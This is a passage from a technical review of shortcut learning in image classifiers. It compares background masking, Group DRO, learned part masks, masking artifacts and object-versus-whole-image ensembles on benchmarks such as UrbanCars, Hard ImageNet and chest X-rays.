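Even a perfect foreground mask removes only background pixels. It leaves any misleading cue on the object, and the mask's outline can act as a new cue. Removing the background also removes information that a classifier may need when the object is small or blurred.

### When a second shortcut remains

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to test what happens when a method deals with only one of two misleading cues. In the training images, the scene and a second object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Both cues match in 90.25% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25%.

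The table shows how many points accuracy falls below the average when one or both cues don't match the car. The average weights each group by its share of the training set.

| Method | Cues labelled in training | Unusual scene | Unusual second object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | scene | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
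| Group DRO | second object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With labels for the scene only, Group DRO made the classifier much less dependent on the scene but more than doubled the drop in accuracy for an unusual second object. This happened because each group combines a type of car with a type of scene, and within every group the second object still matches the car 95% of the time. A rule that uses only the fire hydrant or the cow is therefore 95% accurate in every group Group DRO compares.

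Just Train Twice, which infers the rare groups from a first classifier's errors, has a similar problem. After one pass through the data, the first classifier's answers matched the scene in 82.6% of validation images and the second object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Stopping after one pass reduced the drop for unusual scenes to 8.1 points but raised the drop for unusual objects to 13.3. Stopping after two raised the drop for scenes to 23.3 points and reduced the drop for objects to 5.3.

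A saliency map that keeps both the car and the hydrant would presumably have the same effect as labelling only the scene, though Li and colleagues did not test such a map. OCCAM's high scores on UrbanCars don't show whether this is true, because its CLIP classifier never trained on the biased images.

A shortcut can also lie on the object. The watermark on ImageNet's carton photographs runs across the middle of the picture, so a perfect mask of the box would keep it. Li and colleagues retrained the final layer of a ResNet-50 on images with changed backgrounds. The background gap shrank from 5.2 to 4.7 points, but adding a watermark to the test images still lowered accuracy by 25.0 points, compared with 25.4 before. They report that after retraining, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, which they count as a stronger shortcut. ImageNet has only 50 validation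 images per class, so that difference is three images. The UrbanCars results are much better evidence that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another.

Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on the same features. Each layer trains on images with one kind of change, such as swapped backgrounds or added watermarks. Another layer estimates which kind of change d an image x shows, and the method uses these estimates to weight the class scores z_d:

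z(x) = Σ_d p(d | x) z_d(x).

The layers are separate because one change can interfere with another. For example, altering textures so that a classifier relies on them less can make a watermark more visible. On ImageNet, the ensemble cut the loss from watermarks to 6.2 points and the background gap to 3.8. It doesn't need shortcut labels for individual images, but someone has to know which shortcuts exist and how to alter each one.

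### Chest drains and furniture inside the mask

Aniraj and colleagues tested iFAM, their two-stage model that learns its own mask, on chest X-rays showing signs of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a drainage tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. Worst-group AUC is the AUC for the patient group in which the classifier least reliably ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Guessing would score 50 in the table.

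| Classifier | Average AUC | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 90.9 | 45.5 |
| PDiscoFormer (late masking) | 92.6 | 48.1 |
| iFAM, eight parts | 92.1 | 65.9 |
| iFAM, suspect regions removed | 91.1 | 69.0 |
| Ground-truth boxes | 92.4 | 72.0 |
| Seg-ERM, trained with extra supervision | 93.3 | 82.0 |

One of iFAM's eight parts covered the centre of the chest, where pneumothorax is rare but tubes are common. Excluding this part raised worst-group AUC from 65.9 to 67.3. Discarding patches unusually far from their part's prototype raised it further, to 69.0, although average AUC fell by a point overall.

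Even with ground-truth boxes, worst-group AUC was 20 points below average AUC, probably because the tube often ends near the trapped air, so a box around the air can include the tube. Seg-ERM's higher score shows that a classifier can do better on these images, though not from a correct location alone.

On MetaShift's cats and dogs, one of the eight parts covered indoor furnishings, probably because most of the cats in the training set were indoors. Removing that part raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%, and also discarding doubtful patches raised it to 83.0%. This is still below the 88.6% that iFAM reached with four parts and no corrections. The same corrections raised PDiscoFormer's accuracy by only 1.3 points on MetaShift and hardly changed its worst-group AUC on the X-rays. With late masking, the remaining parts can already contain information from the removed one.

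A person can find the faulty part by looking at a few images. Aniraj and colleagues also describe an automatic method that removes each part in turn and checks whether accuracy on validation images improves. This would probably fail if the validation images had the same bias as the training set, because a part that detects sofas helps the model recognize cats when all the cats are indoors.

### What the outline reveals

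The hole that a removed object leaves in a photograph can reveal the object's class. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) trained a classifier on images with such holes from Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes whose objects are strongly linked to their surroundings. The classifier scored 97.8% without seeing the objects, while one trained on whole images scored 97.3%.

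On a second test set with constant backgrounds, the classifier for images with holes still scored 73.9%, while guessing among 15 classes would score about 7%. Most of its accuracy there probably came from the holes. Covering the object and counting the remaining correct answers can therefore greatly overstate how much a classifier uses the scene.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of a mask's outline from that of its fill colour. They covered the object in ImageNet photographs, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner, which kept the mask's area and colour but not the object's shape. A ResNet-50 relied on the shape of black and grey masks, particularly for classes such as sunglasses and obelisks. Colour contributed too, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks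 grey. The broken mask also uncovers parts of the object, so the accuracy difference for a single masking method doesn't measure the effect of shape alone. Comparing methods on the same masks largely avoids this problem.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe the leak mathematically. Let M be the mask, C the class and x′ the image after removal. With I(A; B) for how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B,

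I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The first term on the right is the class information that the remaining pixels add to the mask, and the second is the class information in the mask itself. The third is the class information that the mask would still add to x′. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, the mask is visible in x′, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

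In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only on binary masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on full images. These masks marked the pixels that attribution methods ranked highest, so they showed more detail than an object's outline, and a foreground mask would probably reveal less.

Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD, reduces the leak by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. A network then found it much harder to tell which pixels were original. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD. The method suits scattered pixels better than a whole background, because a large smooth area would still show where the object ends.

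When a classifier receives only the cow, the outline is legitimate evidence because it is part of the cow. But the mask leaks harmful information if its shape depends on the background. For example, a saliency map might include reeds around birds on a lake but cut out birds in a forest cleanly, so a ragged outline would indicate water.

The risk is greater when the mask is learned together with the classifier. Aniraj and colleagues trained a version of iFAM with a single part and without the assumptions about what parts should look like. Its worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was 79.1%, compared with 88.6% for the full model, which had four parts. Having fewer parts may explain some of the drop. The rest could be because the mask encoded the class in its shape or selected more of the background.

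### Artificial inputs

Black or grey areas can also mislead a classifier that has rarely seen them. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. When they blacked out random 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". With a quarter of the image covered, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content. Many predictions also changed when the least important patches were covered first, so the loss of useful evidence can't be the main reason.

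A vision transformer largely avoided the problem when Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the covered patches instead of painting the patches black. Training the ResNet on images with half the patches removed also reduced the bias considerably. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise shows images that transformers still classify correctly after tokens are dropped, but that a ResNet-50 misclassifies when they are masked.

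Covering random patches of an image is particularly harmful to accuracy, because the patches form a grid that resembles a maze. Balasubramanian and Feizi averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy over all amounts of covering, from none of the image to all of it. With black patches, the average was 18% when they covered patches in random order and 34% when they covered the most important patches first. The second order removes more useful evidence, but the covered patches lie together and look less like a maze. A foreground mask also removes connected areas, so it should do less harm than random patches. The fill may still cause some of the accuracy loss when researchers delete the background and test a fixed classifier.

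The colour used to cover an object can bias the classifier toward a specific wrong class. When Balasubramanian and Feizi covered prairie grouse with black, the ResNet often predicted "black grouse", another bird. It classified covered bee-eaters as kites or vultures. In such cases, the masking test understates how much the classifier could have learned from the surroundings.

The proposed remedy, layer masking, brings something like token dropping to convolutional networks without retraining them. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow band beyond the edge of the visible region with averages of neighbouring values, which avoids a sharp artificial edge. After the convolution, it keeps every position that depends on at least one visible input and discards the rest. With random patches, layer masking averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 24% for grey patches and 18% for black.

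Training a network on images with grey patches makes it much less sensitive to their colour, but Balasubramanian and Feizi found that it could still use their outline. Filling the masked area with a generative network avoids unnatural colours but may put back what the mask removed, such as a dog's snout.

### Deleting the wrong thing

A map that selects the wrong object is a more serious problem than a visible outline. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova and colleagues classified boxes from a general object detector instead of whole images. On Hard ImageNet, this lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 76.4% for a ConvNeXt and from 74.4% to 57.3% for SigLIP 2. Fine-tuning the ConvNeXt on cropped objects lowered its accuracy further, to 72.3%.

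The classes that lose accuracy include balance beams, sunglasses and swimming caps. In photographs of these, a person may look more like the main object than the labelled object does. Janouskova and colleagues attribute the losses to the choice of box. When they prompted the detector with the correct label, combining the box with the whole image improved accuracy by 0.8 points in one version and 4.1 in another. A real classifier doesn't have the label, so these gains show only what better localisation could achieve.

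### When the background helps

The background is most useful when the object provides little evidence. In the earlier example of cows and camels, a background that is right 95% of the time contributes log-odds of 2.94. A badly blurred cow might contribute only 0.5. The probability of "cow" would then be 62% from the animal alone and 97% with the grass included. Deleting the grass makes the classifier much less certain, and it also causes more errors if cows still usually stand on grass.

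Training a classifier to ignore backgrounds can have a similar drawback. Xiao and colleagues found that training on ImageNet-9's Mixed-Rand images raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs. Some of that loss may come from training on cut-and-pasted images rather than from ignoring backgrounds.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, tested the two abilities separately. They pasted objects from ten classes onto coloured backgrounds or photographs of scenes, with each class usually on its own type of background. One test puts clear objects on the wrong backgrounds, so the classifier has to ignore the context. The other keeps the usual backgrounds but degrades the objects with blur, fog and similar effects, so the context helps.

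Ying and colleagues trained 170 networks on each dataset, using ordinary training and several methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Networks that were more accurate on clear objects with the wrong background tended to be less accurate on degraded objects, with correlations of −0.94 for coloured backgrounds and −0.88 for scenes. On coloured backgrounds, all five existing methods for learning causal features improved accuracy on the first test but reduced it on the second.

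The design of the tests exaggerates this conflict. In the test with degraded objects, the background always matches the class, so a rule that used only the background would score 100%. In the other test, the same rule would score close to zero. Real backgrounds are rarely so informative or so consistently wrong. Still, the correlations show that a gain on Waterbirds or Mixed-Rand may come with a loss on images where the background would have helped.

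The researchers argue that a network can do well on both tests if it represents objects and backgrounds separately and gives more weight to objects while still using backgrounds. To test the effect of separation, they rotated the internal features of trained networks so that object and background information overlapped more. On scenes, accuracy with wrong backgrounds fell from 43.2% to 35.3%, but accuracy on degraded objects rose from 82.5% to 87.4%. The average of the two fell by only 1.5 points, which is weak evidence that separation helps with both tasks.

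Their training method adds two kinds of images. Some show the object on a random background and keep the object's label. Others black out the object, and the network has to classify the background. The second kind makes the network less likely to discard the context. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with Fish, the best existing method in their tests.

| Backgrounds | Training | Clear object, wrong background | Degraded object, usual background |
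|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | ordinary | 29.1% | 95.2% |
| Colours | Fish | 41.1% | 92.7% |
| Colours | with added images | 43.0% | 92.0% |
| Scenes | ordinary | 35.4% | 71.9% |
| Scenes | Fish | 36.9% | 71.3% |
| Scenes | with added images | 36.8% | 73.9% |

On scenes, the method improved both results by only 1.5 and 1.9 points over ordinary training. On colours, it still improved one result but worsened the other. It needs background labels and object masks, but masks from SAM worked about as well as exact ones.

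### Separate predictions for object and whole image

Another approach is to classify the object and the whole image separately and decide for each image which answer to use. Janouskova and colleagues (2024) find the object with a text-prompted detector and train one classifier on the cropped objects and another on whole images. If the detector finds nothing or has low confidence, the system uses the whole-image classifier.

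If there is a usable crop, the simplest rule compares the classifier's answers for the crop and the whole image and takes the more confident one. In one example, CLIP labels the crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole image "car" with 80%. In another, it labels the crop of an apple "apple" with 99% and the whole image "tennis ball" with 89%. The rule picks the correct label both times. A more cautious rule accepts the crop's answer whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise compares the two confidences.

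The table shows accuracy for several ways of combining the classifiers. The column "rule chosen on validation data" gives the accuracy of whichever rule did best on the validation set. The last column gives the accuracy of two whole-image classifiers combined, to show how much of a gain could come just from using two networks.

| Test set | Whole image | Object | Both, rule chosen on validation data | Both, cautious rule | Two whole-image classifiers |
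|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious | 43.2% | 91.3% | 43.0% | 91.3% | 40.0% |
| Hard ImageNet, unusual backgrounds | 81.3% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 82.9% |
| Stanford Dogs | 90.3% | 91.3% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| FungiTastic | 43.2% | 43.1% | 48.3% | 44.7% | 48.5% |

On Hard ImageNet, combining an object classifier with a whole-image classifier clearly did better than using either alone or combining two whole-image classifiers, but the detector's prompts included the correct label. On FungiTastic, a mushroom photograph dataset, combining two whole-image classifiers did just as well, so the gain there is not evidence for treating the object separately.

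Spawrious shows the danger of choosing the rule on biased data. The validation images paired dogs with the same landscapes as the training images did, and the whole-image classifier got 99.9% of them right. The chosen rule therefore relied on that classifier for the test images too, where the pairing had changed.

The 2024 work reports that the combination doubled the accuracy of BioCLIP, a CLIP model for biology, on FungiTastic, from 18.6% to 37.8%. This can't be correct if all the scores use the same measure. The rule always picks one of two answers, so its accuracy can't exceed the sum of their accuracies, 18.6% + 16.9% = 35.5%. In the 2025 work, which uses a different detector setup and rule, Janouskova and colleagues report only 18.8% for the combination, compared with 18.6% for whole images.

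The 2025 version, which compares the best box with the whole image, no longer needs the label to find objects in ImageNet photographs. The table shows results for a ConvNeXt without further training and for a simple control that crops the centre of every image.

| Test set | Whole image | Selected box | Combined | Centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
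| CounterAnimal, hard group | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 13.8% |

The fallback recovered all of the loss on Hard ImageNet, and the combination beat the whole image on the other four test sets. But on CounterAnimal and ObjectNet, cropping the centre gave nearly the same gain without locating the object. Locating the object made a large difference only on ImageNet-A. With SigLIP 2, the combination gained 4.9 points on ImageNet-A and 3.3 on ObjectNet, and lost 1.3 on Hard ImageNet.

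Keeping the whole image as an option also brings back some of the shortcut. On Spawrious, a ConvNeXt fine-tuned on cropped dogs scored 94.3%, and the whole-image classifier scored 37.9%. Together they scored 83.0%, because the combining rule sometimes chose the whole-image classifier's confident wrong answer over the correct one.
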